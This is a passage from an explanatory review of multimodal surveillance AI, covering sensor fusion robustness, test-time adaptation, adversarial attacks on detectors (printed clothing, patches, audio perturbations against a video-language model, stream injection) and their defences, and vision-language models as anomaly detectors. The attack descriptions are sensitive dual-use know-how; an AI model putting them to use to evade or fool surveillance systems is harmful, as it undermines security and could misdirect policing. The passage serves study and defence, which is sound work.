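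The joint loss is larger because each signal partly makes up for damage to the other. When only the video is noisy, the model can still recognise a barking dog by its bark. Suppose a model fails only when neither signal is enough, which happens with probability $v$ for video and $a$ for sound. If damage raises these by $\Delta v$ and $\Delta a$, the total loss is:

$$(v+\Delta v)(a+\Delta a) - va = a\,\Delta v + v\,\Delta a + \Delta v\,\Delta a$$

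The first two terms are the losses from damaging each signal separately. The last term is the extra loss when neither signal can compensate for the other. If each signal alone fails 40% of the time when clean and 60% when damaged, accuracy is 84% with no damage, 76% with one signal damaged and 64% with both. Damaging either signal alone therefore lowers accuracy by eight points, while damaging both lowers it by 20.

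CAV-MAE doesn't make two separate decisions, as this model assumes, so the model explains the pattern but not its exact size. CAV-MAE's joint network also relates sounds to parts of the picture, and when both are noisy, it can detect relationships that aren't there.

### Can a model adapt to the damage while it runs?

Test-time adaptation changes a model's internal numbers during use, based on the data it receives. Nobody has labelled this data, so the model can't check its answers. Many methods reduce entropy instead, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If the model gives class $i$ probability $p_i$, the entropy is:

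$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A clip rated 50% gunshot and 50% firework has an entropy of 0.69. If the model changes its rating to 95% and 5%, entropy falls to 0.20. This is an improvement only if the model gives the higher rating to the correct label.

TENT, a widely used method, lowers entropy by adjusting the numbers that rescale signals throughout the network. On VGGSound-2C, it reduced CAV-MAE's accuracy from 35.5% to 19.1%. Most of the model's guesses were wrong because both inputs were badly damaged, so TENT often made it more confident in a mistake. A model can also reach zero entropy by giving every clip the same answer with complete confidence.

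This seems to be what happened when the researchers ran TENT through all 15 corruptions without resetting the model. From the second corruption onwards, its accuracy stayed below 0.4%, close to the roughly 0.32% (one in 309) it would get by naming the same class for every clip.

AV2C, the paper's own method, reached 44.1%. It ignores clips whose prediction entropy is above 40% of the maximum, and clips whose predictions are too similar to the recent average, which keeps one answer from dominating. It gives more weight to the remaining clips with the most confident predictions. It then changes only the part of the joint network that controls how much each piece of sound or picture influences the others. READ, an older method, changes the same part but doesn't filter clips this way.

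| Method | VGGSound-2C, reset for each corruption | VGGSound-2C, never reset | Kinetics-2C, reset for each corruption | Kinetics-2C, never reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.5% | 35.5% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| TENT | 19.1% | 0.4% | 58.3% | 6.9% |
| READ | 38.7% | 37.0% | 62.3% | 33.9% |
| AV2C | 44.1% | 42.3% | 62.3% | 59.8% |

Filtering probably accounts for most of AV2C's advantage over TENT. EATA, which filters clips but adjusts the same kind of parameters as TENT, scored 43.0% on VGGSound-2C with resets. Even AV2C recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost to damage.

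The columns without resets matter most for a street camera, because it gets no notice when rain turns to fog. *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting* (Maharana, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) found that most methods ended up less accurate than the unadapted model when both signals kept changing. The paper's method, AVReCAP, saves earlier versions of the fusion layer, each with a brief statistical description of the data it was adapted to, and restores the matching version when similar data returns. It gained about six points over the unadapted model on VGGSound-2C. Afterwards, its accuracy on clean data was 2.9% lower, compared with 27.9% lower for READ.

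Surveillance footage may be harder to adapt to than these test sets, which contain many different actions. A camera in an empty car park might record nothing unusual for weeks, and a model that adapts to that footage could learn to report nothing. Adaptation also makes accuracy tests outdated, since the model in use is no longer the one the testers measured.

### Relying on the wrong sensor

READ's decline also illustrates modality bias, or relying on one signal more than the evidence justifies. In VGGSound, sound is usually more informative than video. But when both were noisy, READ increased the weight of video in the model's sound features by about half over 100 batches of clips.

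Modality bias often begins in training. According to *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (2024), nearly everyone in the usual colour-thermal training pictures has a clear heat signature, so detectors learn not to recognise people without one. One detector missed a firefighter who was plainly visible in colour but didn't show up in the thermal picture. People behind windows pose the same problem, because ordinary glass blocks thermal radiation.

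Yang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection*, measured how well detectors work when either the infrared or the visible camera is missing. Their datasets included LLVIP, which contains surveillance images of pedestrians, mostly at night. They compared DAMS-DETR, an existing detector that combines both images, with their own Scarf-DETR, which can accept either image alone or both. The scores are percentages on a strict form of mAP that also rewards accurate boxes around objects.

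| Pictures | Detector | Both cameras | Thermal only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP | DAMS-DETR | 69.6 | 69.3 | 15.0 |
| LLVIP | Scarf-DETR | 69.6 | 69.3 | 55.5 |
| M³FD (people, vehicles and traffic lights) | DAMS-DETR | 52.9 | 26.9 | 46.6 |
| M³FD | Scarf-DETR | 54.4 | 41.0 | 51.4 |

On LLVIP, adding the colour camera to the thermal one improved DAMS-DETR's score by only 0.3 points. A buyer who tested it with both cameras working would see an excellent score and could not tell that the system depended almost entirely on the thermal camera. If that camera failed, the score would fall to 15.0. Scarf-DETR scored 55.5 with the colour camera alone, so the colour pictures contained far more usable information than DAMS-DETR had learned to use.

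A fused model that is missing an input can perform worse than a model that never had that input. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) compared models trained on text and pictures with models trained on text alone. When the pictures were missing, the text-only models did better, probably because the fused models had learned to interpret each input with the help of the other.

### Training for a missing sensor

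Modality dropout removes one signal at random during training so that the network learns to work without it. The usual form discards half of each affected pair of images. Yang and colleagues kept both images by splitting the pair and training on each one separately. The table shows their results on FLIR, a dataset of road scenes.

| Share of training pairs split | Both cameras | Colour only | Thermal only |
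|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 18.5 | 42.2 |
| 20% | 50.4 | 32.9 | 47.9 |
| 60% | 50.1 | 37.5 | 48.7 |
| 100% | 46.0 | 39.8 | 49.0 |

Splitting 60% of the pairs doubled the colour-only score without lowering the score when both cameras worked. Splitting all of them lowered the two-camera score by about four points, because the network was never trained on the two pictures together. The usual form of dropout at 60% scored 34.2 with colour only and 49.0 with both, so even this simple version is worthwhile here.

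Results outside colour-thermal detection are less consistent. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) compared modality dropout with plain early fusion on two datasets. With inputs missing, dropout raised the score from 0.754 to 0.775 on one dataset but lowered it from 0.671 to 0.667 on the other.

Dropout also has limits when many inputs fail. *MuteBench* (2026) tested six fusion designs on medical and wearable sensors. One model, trained with up to 40% of its inputs missing, fell from a score of 0.956 to 0.864 on one dataset when half were missing. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) found that complex methods for handling missing inputs didn't reliably beat a simple baseline on hospital data.

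A sensor can also be damaged rather than missing. *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance* (2025) describes a variant of dropout for this case that occasionally reduces one picture's contrast and makes it too bright or too dark. In systems that run day and night, the mix of available inputs may also change. *Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality* (2026) considers detectors that may receive any combination of colour, near-infrared and thermal pictures, and proposes a component that checks which ones are usable before combining them.

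### Misaligned views and clocks

Two working sensors can still mislead a fused system if they don't show the same place at the same time. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) notes that colour and thermal cameras usually sit in slightly different positions and often differ in resolution and field of view. The offset between their pictures also depends on distance, so shifting one picture by a fixed amount can't correct it everywhere. For two parallel cameras:

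$$\text{offset in pixels} = \text{distance between cameras} \times \text{pixels per metre}$$

If two cameras are ten centimetres apart and each has the resolution of the security camera in SynDORBench, a person's position differs between the two pictures by about 19 pixels at 5.4 metres and four pixels at 23 metres. Aligning the pictures on the far person still leaves the near one misaligned by about 14 pixels, nearly half the width of their face.

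Research datasets often hide misalignment between sensors because their creators have already aligned the images. *Dual-Correlation Hypergraph Network for Unaligned RGBT Video Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier colour-thermal video detectors for assuming pixel-by-pixel alignment, and introduces a collection of unaligned video to test them. *Strip-Fusion* instead detects objects in each image separately and matches the detections afterwards. This method tolerates an offset between the images but loses some of the fine detail that early fusion could use.

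Clock errors between cameras similarly misalign images of moving people. If one camera lags by a fifth of a second, someone walking across the view at a normal pace appears 28 centimetres behind their actual position. At a distance of 5.4 metres, that is about 52 pixels, more than the width of a face, so in a crowd the software could combine one person's colour picture with another's heat signature.

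Even when a camera and a microphone have synchronized clocks, the microphone records a distant event later because sound travels more slowly than light. A microphone 170 metres from a gunshot records it half a second after a camera records the flash. Software that pairs flashes with bangs must allow for this delay, but the longer the delay it allows, the more likely it is to pair unrelated events.

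### Weighting each sensor by its reliability

Reliability-weighted fusion estimates how good each signal is and gives a poor one less influence. Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues (2026), in *TriNetra*, built such a detector for colour-thermal surveillance. It calculates a reliability score $r$ between 0 and 1 for each thermal picture, then combines the two sets of features $F$:

$$F_{\text{fused}} = F_{\text{colour}} + B(\alpha\, r\, F_{\text{thermal}})$$

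Here $\alpha$ is a learned constant and $B$ is a small network that converts thermal features into a form the rest of the detector can use. The score $r$ is the average of five measurements: contrast, sharpness, the share of pixels that aren't fully black or white, how much the thermal image has in common with the colour image, and alignment.

The team tested the detector on 630 image pairs from M³FD, first clean and then with the thermal images either badly blurred or saturated (so bright that detail disappears). They kept the network the same and changed only the weight on the thermal features. The scores are percentages, based on a more lenient form of mAP than Yang and colleagues mainly used.

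| Weight on thermal features | Clean | Thermal damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Measured for each picture | 70.0 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at the clean average (0.78) | 69.8 | 38.4 |
| Full (1) | 66.7 | 29.2 |
| None (0) | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Measuring reliability improved the score on damaged pictures by about five points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 6.5). Nearly all the benefit came from saturated pictures, which gained almost nine points, compared with 1.5 for blurred ones.

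But the detector still lost 26 points when only one of its cameras was damaged. The team never trained the colour part of the network on these pictures, so the bottom row may understate how well the colour camera works as a backup. On the same collection and with the same lenient measure, Yang and colleagues' detector scored 77.5 without the thermal picture and 80.9 with both. They used a different network and different test pictures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a loss of about three points instead of 26 suggests that it is better to train a detector to work without one camera, and switch that camera off when it is damaged, than to keep using the damaged camera at reduced weight.

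Tang and colleagues also argue for switching off useless signals. In one of their tracking examples, the colour camera alone scored 0.732 and the thermal camera alone 0.002. In another, the scores were 0.006 and 0.378. Combining a good signal with one that contains almost no information can make the result worse. They add that most training data comes from ordinary conditions where both cameras work well, so software has few examples for learning when to ignore one.

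Switching off a bad camera also requires detecting that it is bad, which TriNetra's score often fails to do. Shifting the thermal picture by 24 pixels lowered the score by only 0.011. A blank grey picture still scored 0.405, about half the normal value, because it had no black or white pixels and the software assumed perfect alignment. A frozen thermal picture might also keep a high score, since it can be sharp while showing an empty street from ten minutes ago. Comparing each frame with the previous one would be a simple way to catch this.

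A single score per picture also cannot capture differences between parts of the picture. *MQCODet* (2026) points out that shadows and warm backgrounds can spoil one area and leave the rest usable. A colour camera might show a person under a street lamp clearly but miss another in a dark doorway, so software may need to weight the two cameras differently in each part of the picture.

Better detection doesn't guarantee better tracking either. When Bhise and colleagues passed the reliability score to their tracking software, it followed people and vehicles in simulated data no better than it did without the score. On 14 short clips with damaged thermal images, it kept identities slightly less consistently.

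For some tasks, one suitable sensor may be enough, as *Thermal-Only Crowd Counting with Deployment-Time Privacy Protection* (2026) argues for counting people. A thermal camera works in complete darkness, doesn't record recognisable faces, and, when used alone, produces images that don't have to be aligned with those from another sensor. It would be little use for finding someone on a watchlist of custody photographs, but a city that only needs to know how crowded a square is doesn't have to identify anyone.

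## How well do these systems withstand deliberate deception?

Most of these systems withstand deliberate deception poorly in the laboratory. Researchers who know the model and can alter its input directly often reduce its accuracy to almost zero. Many of these attacks weaken or fail against cameras in real use, but a few work every time, and laboratory scores poorly predict which ones will.

### What can an attacker know and touch?

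A threat model sets out what an attacker knows and can access. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this access and usually prepares the attack on another model, hoping it will also work on the target. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes a mixture of the two, in which someone wears a patch made with full knowledge of one person detector and walks past a camera that may run a different one.

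| What the attacker can touch | What an attack might do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Hide a person with patterned clothes, or show the camera a mask | Being in view |
| The sensor | Dazzle a camera or muffle a microphone | Getting close to the device |
| The data link | Replace the live video with a recording | Access to the network |
| The training data | Teach the model to ignore anyone carrying a certain object | Access before training |
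| The watchlist | Add an innocent person or remove a wanted one | Access to the records |

Attacks on these systems differ in the access and knowledge they require. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that an attacker must hack into the camera system to alter pixels directly, but not to use a patch or a patterned shirt. Tampering with the watchlist requires no knowledge of AI. Police in Minnesota boxed in the wrong car because two digits were missing from a Los Angeles theft report, and a deliberately false entry could cause the same mistake even if every camera worked correctly.

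Adding a second sensor also gives an attacker a second target. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* that models that combine text, images, video and sound inherit the weaknesses of all four.

### Why can a tiny change cause a large error?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. For a model $F$ that takes video $x_v$ and sound $x_a$, the attacker looks for changes $\delta_v$ and $\delta_a$ that solve:

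$$\max_{\delta_v,\,\delta_a} L\big(F(x_v+\delta_v,\;x_a+\delta_a),\,y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta_v\|\le\epsilon_v,\;\; \|\delta_a\|\le\epsilon_a$$

Here $y$ is the right answer and $L$ is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The limits $\epsilon_v$ and $\epsilon_a$ keep the changes small. Setting $\epsilon_v$ to zero gives an attack on the sound alone.

Random noise does much less damage than a deliberate change of the same size because most of it cancels out. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose each of them affects the model's score equally. If every value moves one small step in a random direction, the typical total effect is about $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388 steps. If every value moves in the harmful direction, the total is 150,528 steps, 388 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but many tiny effects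 adding up in this way is a large part of why they fail.

### Attacking only the sound

Tian and Xu (2021) carried out the first systematic study of such attacks on combined sound and video in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* They trained models to recognise musical instruments in the MIT-MUSIC collection and human activities in Kinetics-Sounds, then attacked the sound, the video or both with PGD, a strong white-box method that improves the perturbation over several steps.

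| Model and condition | MIT-MUSIC (104 test videos) | Kinetics-Sounds (3,103 test clips) |
|---|---|---|
| Fused, clean | 88.5% | 72.4% |
| Fused, sound attacked | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Fused, video attacked | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Fused, both attacked | 0% | 0.8% |
| Vision only, clean | 81.7% | 66.1% |
| Sound only, clean | 59.6% | 36.0% |

On MIT-MUSIC, the fused audio-visual model recognised 92 of the 104 videos without an attack and 14 when only the sound was attacked. A model that used only the images, which the attack left unchanged, recognised 85. With sound added, the system therefore recognised seven more videos in normal conditions but 71 fewer when the sound was attacked.

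The vision-only model is still not robust. It has no sound input to attack, but when Tian and Xu attacked its pictures with a weaker, one-step method (FGSM), its score on MIT-MUSIC fell to 11.5%. With the same method used on both its inputs, the fused model did slightly better on MIT-MUSIC, at 15.4%, but worse on Kinetics-Sounds.

Fusion spreads the fault because of how the model adds up its evidence. Its last layer gives each possible answer a score with one part from the picture and one from the sound:

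$$\text{score} = s_{\text{picture}} + s_{\text{sound}}$$

When a system adds scores from the picture and the sound, the addition does not limit how far one can outweigh the other. Suppose the picture favours "cello" over "guitar" by four points and the sound favours it by one. If traffic noise drowns out the music, the sound's contribution may shrink to about zero, and "cello" still wins by four. But an attack can shift the sound to six points in favour of "guitar", which then wins by two.

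Late fusion, which uses two separate detectors, limits deception for only one kind of error. If either detector can raise an alert, an attacker must fool both to hide but only one to cause a false alarm. Requiring both to agree reverses this. A buyer therefore has to decide which attack is worse before choosing between the two rules.

### What has changed since 2021?

Attackers no longer need to know the exact model. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) built eight audio-visual models and attacked one with FGSM. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time on that model and 31.7% of the time, on average, on the other seven. Their stronger attack had an average success rate of 95.2% across all eight, and when they prepared it on seven models together, it fooled the eighth every time.

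These results probably overstate the danger from a complete outsider. The eight models are all the combinations of two picture networks, two sound networks and two ways of merging them, so six of the other seven shared at least one part with the model under attack. All eight were also trained on the same collection. The team counted every misclassification as a success, and Tian and Xu's fused model misclassified 28% of clean clips from the same collection. Ordinary mistakes may therefore account for much of the 31.7%, though they can't explain the 95.2%.

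Larger models have the same weakness. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on VideoLLAMA2, a general model that answers questions about video with sound. Adding the same sound to every clip cut the model's accuracy on a set of everyday clips from 95.6% to 3.9%. Its average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, so confidence scores would have been a poor way to detect the attack.

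However, the team measured the added sound at roughly four times the power of the original soundtrack. A quieter version, at about one and a half times the soundtrack's power, still succeeded 89% of the time. People would probably hear either version, although on a busy street they might not find it unusual.

Hussain and colleagues also found that their attacks rarely transferred to other models. But they tested this with one of their weakest attacks, which succeeded only 10.3% of the time on the model it was made for, so a low rate on other models was to be expected. The loud version did fail on a different kind of sound, succeeding on only 13.8% of clips of musical performances. The team added all of these sounds digitally rather than playing them through a loudspeaker to a microphone.

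### From the laboratory to the street

A physical attack has to survive printing, distance, changing light and the camera's processing. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that printers don't reproduce a digital pattern's colours accurately, and that a camera records different pixel values for the same scene 30 seconds later, even under constant laboratory conditions. In preliminary tests for *STROKE* (2026), an attack's success rate fell from 99% digitally to 46% after it was photographed with a phone.

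Printed clothing can hide people even from detectors that have defences against such attacks. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two actors turning in a circle in a printed shirt and trousers. An undefended person detector missed them in 96% of the images, and with each of nine defences added, it still missed them in at least 65%. Larger patterns are harder to defend against. One of the nine defences worked well against patches of the usual size but gave no significant protection when the patch was one and a half times as wide.

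This is the strongest physical evidence here, but it has limits. The team designed the clothes with access to the detector and defended versions of it. The detector is a 2015 design, and the sample was only two people. A face matcher would need a separate test because it looks for faces, not whole bodies.

Some attacks that appear to deceive a detector only block its view. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) presents the first technical results of GuardAI, an EU-funded research project. Plain grey squares placed on objects in drone pictures cut a detector's average precision from 0.993 to 0.165, about as much as squares of random colours did. A grey square has no pattern designed to fool the detector, so it presumably worked by covering the small objects underneath. This is still a problem for the operator, but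 hardening the model against adversarial patterns won't solve it.

The best test on commercial products used car cameras that read traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks meant to hide signs from the cameras on four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

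One likely reason is that the cars remember. Once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the sign, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the camera might read it. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack works on each frame with independent probability $q$, then over $n$ frames:

$$P(\text{hidden throughout}) = q^n \qquad P(\text{false detection at least once}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

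A watchlist camera that raises an alert on any single matching frame should be harder to hide from than to trigger falsely. If each frame is independent, an attack that hides a face in 90% of frames keeps it hidden for all of 20 frames only 12% of the time. An attack that creates a false match in just 10% of frames causes a false alert 88% of the time. In practice, neighbouring frames are alike, so hiding is easier than these figures suggest and causing a false alert is harder. An operator could reduce false alerts by requiring several matching frames, but that would make hiding easier.

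A low transfer rate also does not guarantee safety. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a physical attack on cameras that follow a moving target. Its most transferable pattern succeeded only 18.2% of the time on average against other models, but it still worked on commercial systems. A police force that wants to know whether its cameras are vulnerable has to test those cameras, with their own software and mounting, because an average over other products is very weak evidence about them.

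### False faces and false streams

A presentation attack presents something false to a working sensor, such as a printed face, a silicone mask or a recorded voice. An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds a false signal, such as a recording of an empty corridor, directly into the system. In a presentation attack on a watchlist camera, a wanted man may cover his face to avoid a match, or someone may wear a likeness of another person's face to cause one.

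The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test detectors of presentation attacks. It uses two main error rates:

$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks classified as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of that type}} \qquad \text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine presentations classified as attacks}}{\text{all genuine presentations}}$$

APCER and BPCER stand for attack presentation and bona fide presentation classification error rate. Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack. Suppose they present 100 printed photographs, 100 phone screens and 100 silicone masks, and the detector accepts one photograph, two screens and 30 masks. The average error is 11%, but an attacker would choose a mask, so the useful figure is 30%.

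Phones and border gates can tolerate a fairly high BPCER because a genuine user can try again, which isn't possible with a street camera. London's deployments in 2026 scanned an average of about 15,800 faces each, so a BPCER of 1% would produce about 160 false warnings per deployment, compared with about ten watchlist alerts. It would also be hard to define an attack, because someone with a scarf over their face in winter may be hiding or just keeping warm.

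These checks look for signs of paper, screens or silicone, and an injected video needn't contain any. The usual defence is to authenticate the stream. The camera attaches a timestamp or sequence number to each frame, along with a digital signature made with a secret key. The receiver rejects replayed frames and frames with a bad signature. The cryptography is well understood and, unlike most defences in this field, doesn't depend on guessing what the attack will look like.

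A signature proves only which device sent the frame and that nobody changed it on the way. A picture of a man in a mask would still carry a valid signature. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) point out in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* that keys don't stop an insider who already holds valid ones, or an attacker who has taken over the camera.

### Do the other defences work?

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with the right answers, to the training data. It is probably the best-tested defence, but it reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Pikoulis and colleagues include a comparison on small images in which an ordinary model scored 93.8% on clean images and 0% under the PGD attack, while an adversarially trained model scored 86.0% and 54.2%. For sound and video, Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that methods based on adversarial training beat other defences by 10.9 points. *Vulnerability-Aware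 Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that training should not treat all modalities alike, because some are much easier to attack than others.

Training a detector on attacks protects it mainly against the kind of attack it trained on. One of the nine defended detectors in the clothing study had trained on faint noise across the whole picture. Its average precision fell from 93.7% to 6.0% against simulated clothes with a strong pattern.

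Tian and Xu's own defence has a related problem. When both signals were attacked, it raised accuracy on MIT-MUSIC from 15.4% to 42.3% without lowering accuracy on clean videos. But they tested it only against FGSM, and it may not withstand PGD, a stronger attack. When the sound was attacked, their undefended model kept 50% accuracy under FGSM but only 13.5% under PGD.

Purification tries to clean each picture before the model sees it. GuardAI's version, VisionGuard, raised accuracy on aerial pictures under PGD from 0% to 63.0%. It also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 87.1% to 70.9%, and it cleans every picture because it can't tell which ones someone has attacked. If a share $a$ of pictures is under attack, VisionGuard improves average accuracy only when:

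$$63.0\,a > (87.1-70.9)(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a > 0.20$$

Few cameras will face attacks on a fifth of their pictures. A guard at a sensitive site might still accept the loss, since one successful attack could matter more than many ordinary mistakes. Speed is also an obstacle. On a small computer of the kind installed beside cameras, VisionGuard took 7.6 seconds to clean one high-resolution face picture, and a lighter version took 3.1 seconds.

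VisionGuard's best-looking result is the least convincing. On face pictures, it scored 78.4% against an attack that adapts to the defence, well above an older purifier's 55.7%. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the difference to masked gradients, meaning the defence hides the information the attack uses to find harmful changes. Those changes may still exist, and an attacker may find them by searching in another way.

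Cross-sensor consistency checks compare what different sensors report. Hallyburton and Pajic built one for a simulated city in which cars and roadside units share what their laser scanners detect. The software works out which objects each unit should be able to detect and compares them with what the unit reports. Units whose reports often conflict with those from trusted units are given less weight in the combined picture. This reduced the error caused by attackers by 94%, and the software identified compromised units with nearly 90% accuracy. The method needs overlapping views, so it would not work for a lone camera in an alley.

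GuardAI tested an infrared camera as a fallback for a colour one. With heavy random noise in both pictures, the colour detector scored 20.3 on a strict measure of detection, the infrared one 27.5 and the two together 28.4. Combining them barely improved the score over infrared alone, and it lowered precision from 66% to 52% because the software keeps most detections made by only one camera. The combination also failed against a patch designed to fool both cameras.

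The project also compares the outputs of two networks on the same picture. One draws a box around a person, the other outlines the person's shape, and a mismatch suggests tampering. Attacks often caused such mismatches even when accuracy remained fairly high. But the researchers have not yet tested the check against an attacker who knows about it and keeps the two outputs consistent, as a serious attacker would try to do.

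### What a certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing avoids this race between attack and defence by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the system's answer. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. A small perturbation shifts the range of noisy copies only slightly, so the new range mostly overlaps the old one and the vote can't change much.

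Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than the radius:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

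$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}\,\big(1.28-(-1.28)\big) = 0.32$$

In the worst case, a change of exactly this size brings both probabilities to 0.5, and the vote is tied.

The radius limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. A radius of 0.32 spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels allows each value to change by 0.0008, about a fifth of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Turning one pixel from black to white makes a total change of 1.73, more than five times the radius. Changing each value in a ten-by-ten-pixel patch by half the brightness range makes a total change 27 times the radius. The certificate therefore does not cover a printed shirt, a mask or a sticker on a number plate.

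More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. The system estimates the probabilities by running the model on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence. Running that many copies also takes a lot of computation for live video. In a fused system, a certificate for the picture doesn't cover the sound. No certificate covers a replaced stream or a false watchlist entry.

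The certificate also guarantees only that tiny changes to the image will not change the answer, not that the answer is right. If the software has matched a passer-by to a picture of his brother, the match will stay wrong after any such change.

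## Can general vision-language models be trusted to watch cameras?

Published tests don't yet support letting a general vision-language model raise alerts without human supervision. Given a vague instruction, a model often labels nearly all footage normal, while other models and wordings produce false reports of crimes and fires. However, most of these tests used small models, and there don't seem to be any published tests of the strongest late-2026 models on surveillance video.

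### From learned routine to written instructions

An operator can give a vision-language model a written instruction, such as "report anyone climbing the fence", and the model will check each clip for it without training specific to that task. It can also describe the scene, so the person reviewing an alert can compare the description with the video.

Earlier video anomaly detectors learn what is normal from ordinary footage instead of following instructions. In one common design, the software predicts each frame from the frames before it and uses its error as the anomaly score:

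$$s_t = \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the real frame and $\hat{x}_t$ is the predicted one. The error is small when people walk past and large when they fight, but a sudden change in light can also make it large. Other detectors reduce each person to a moving skeleton, which makes them less sensitive to the background and hides people's identities, but also leaves out objects such as knives. Neither design identifies what an event means, so a brass band may trigger an alert as readily as a fight.

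Written instructions are more flexible, but software can accept an instruction without following it. Song and Lee (2026) examined LaGoVAD, a specialised detector that takes a written definition of the event to look for, in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*. On a test meant to measure how well detectors adapt to changing definitions, a part of the network that never receives the definition scored 84.7% on a collection of violent videos, against 85.9% for the whole system. When the test covered only whether the whole system could tell requested events from other anomalies, it did no better than guessing on two of three collections. An operator who typed "explosion" might therefore get much the same alerts as one who typed "shooting".

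### Why a good ranking doesn't supply a threshold

Researchers usually score anomaly detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false ones at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomalous frame scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged, even though that could push thousands of ordinary frames over a fixed threshold.

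A model with a high AUC can also perform poorly at the thresholds a control room could use. In *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, Song and Lee (2026) tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance videos. The average AUC was about 85%. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of normal frames, or about 14 minutes of false alarms a day on a quiet camera, the models caught only about 16% of anomalous frames.

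Asking a model for a plain yes or no makes this worse. The model gives each answer a probability and then outputs the more likely one, so clips with a 56% and a 94% probability of "yes" get the same answer. Using only the answers instead of the probabilities cut the average AUC on UCF-Crime from 85.3% to 72.2%.

A model that answers yes or no is in effect applying a 50% threshold that nobody chose for the task. Among the clips to which the models answered "no", those with a higher probability of "yes" contained more real anomalies. An operator who can see the probabilities could lower the threshold and find some of these events, but would also get more false alerts. The tests covered only models whose probabilities anyone can compute, and a commercial service may not reveal them. Asking for a rating instead helps only partly, because the models used on average about 13 of the 91 possible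 answers on a scale from 0.0 to 9.0.

Tied scores also make some published results unreliable. The usual scoring method for UCF-Crime counts tied frames one at a time, so the result depends on their order. For scores taken from answers alone, the best and worst orderings differed by an average of 31 points.

### The Charlotte study

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026), Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, for decisions instead of a ranking. They cut test videos from two surveillance collections, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one, two or three seconds and told the model to output 1 for an anomaly and 0 otherwise. They counted a clip as anomalous if even one of its frames was anomalous.

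They tried 13 instructions. They wrote one themselves and had versions of ChatGPT and Gemini write the other 12, in short, medium and long forms. Each instruction came with and without a list of the collection's own anomaly types, such as fighting and theft. The main score was F1, which is low if either precision or recall is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

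| Collection and instruction | Clip length | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, winning instruction with types | 3 s | 81% | 53% | 0.64 |
| ShanghaiTech, same instruction without types | 3 s | 100% | 4% | 0.09 |
| ShanghaiTech, best instruction without types | 3 s | 82% | 18% | 0.29 |
| ShanghaiTech, worst instruction with types | 3 s | 90% | 9% | 0.16 |
| CHAD, best instruction with types | 2 s | 90% | 34% | 0.48 |
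| CHAD, best instruction without types | 1 s | 93% | 16% | 0.27 |

When the instructions didn't name the types of anomaly, the model was strongly biased towards answering "normal". It was nearly always right when it raised an alert, but it missed more than 80% of the anomalous clips under every instruction. Naming the types raised one instruction's F1 from 0.09 to 0.64, though the best instruction without types had already reached 0.29. Even with the types named, the model missed almost half the anomalies.

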